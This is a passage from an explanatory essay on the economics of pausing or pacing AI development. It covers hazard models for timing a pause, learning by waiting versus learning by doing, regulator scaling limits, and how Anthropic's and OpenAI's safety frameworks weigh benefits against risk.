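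In Gan's model, a short pause lowers the total risk if safety research removes more future hazard than operating the existing model adds during the pause. At the start of the scenario, a month's pause removes about 0.119 from the total hazard of 1.39 and adds about 0.002. By month 16, the existing model is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that a pause raises the total risk. If safety research achieved nothing, reserving minimum shares of computing power for it and thereby delaying completion by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

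The AI Futures Project prefers to save most of the slowdown for later, when more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan finds that waiting is better only under particular conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge loses its value, the best time for a year's pause is month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. With either change alone, the best time is at or near the start. The case for an early pause is therefore fairly strong. It is consistent with Bostrom's short pause before deployment only if that pause comes before the system is highly dangerous to operate.

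Dangers unrelated to AI are a weaker reason to hurry. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce AI risk by about 1% and raise the risk from natural disasters by only 0.0001%. It concludes that the delay would still reduce total risk after adding nuclear war and climate change. The 1% is a guess, but even if it were hundreds of times too high, the reduction in AI risk would outweigh the added risk from natural disasters.

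### Waiting while people learn about the harms

Waiting can also help even when it doesn't reduce the danger, because people may learn whether the technology is harmful. According to Gan's summary of a 2024 study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society should adopt a technology gradually when people learn about its risks over time.

Suppose, for example, that a system has a 90% chance of being harmless, which would be worth 100, and a 10% chance of doing irreversible harm, which would be worth −500. Releasing it now has an expected value of 90 − 50, or 40, which is better than never releasing it. If waiting a year would reveal which case is true, the developer could release the system only if it is harmless. At a 5% discount rate, waiting is worth about 86 today. Waiting is better than releasing now at any discount rate below 81% a year, so people with very different rates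 should make the same choice.

The example assumes that people can learn the truth without a release. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's work, from learning by doing, where people discover a technology's effects only by using it more widely. Some harms of AI may appear only after millions of people use a system, so delaying its release would not reveal them.

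Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that a regulator limit how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and revise the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator does not know what the company is learning or how far the company's interests differ from society's. Among policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator will still want to follow later, at least if the technology has a finite number of levels. But the regulator in the model has one constant discount rate. A committee whose members discount at different rates could still reverse its plans.

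### How companies weigh benefits against risk

The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes how the company aims to ensure, from the perspective of the world at large, that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". A cost-benefit test like this depends on all the choices that a cap is meant to avoid. In Jones's model, for example, with γ at 2 and fast growth, a launch with a 20% extinction risk fails the test if AI leaves lifespans unchanged but passes if AI doubles them.

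Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judges that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company will not follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself.

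Before OpenAI loosened its ban on releasing high-risk models, the ban was closer to a cap on risk because it applied regardless of the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite both companies' frameworks, and Google DeepMind's, for the view that scaling up slowly allows time to develop protections. That view supports some delay, but a company still has to decide how much benefit to give up for it.

Many of the people in danger have no influence over any AI company, so the moral argument for a cap also bears on who should set it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* similarly argues that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development.
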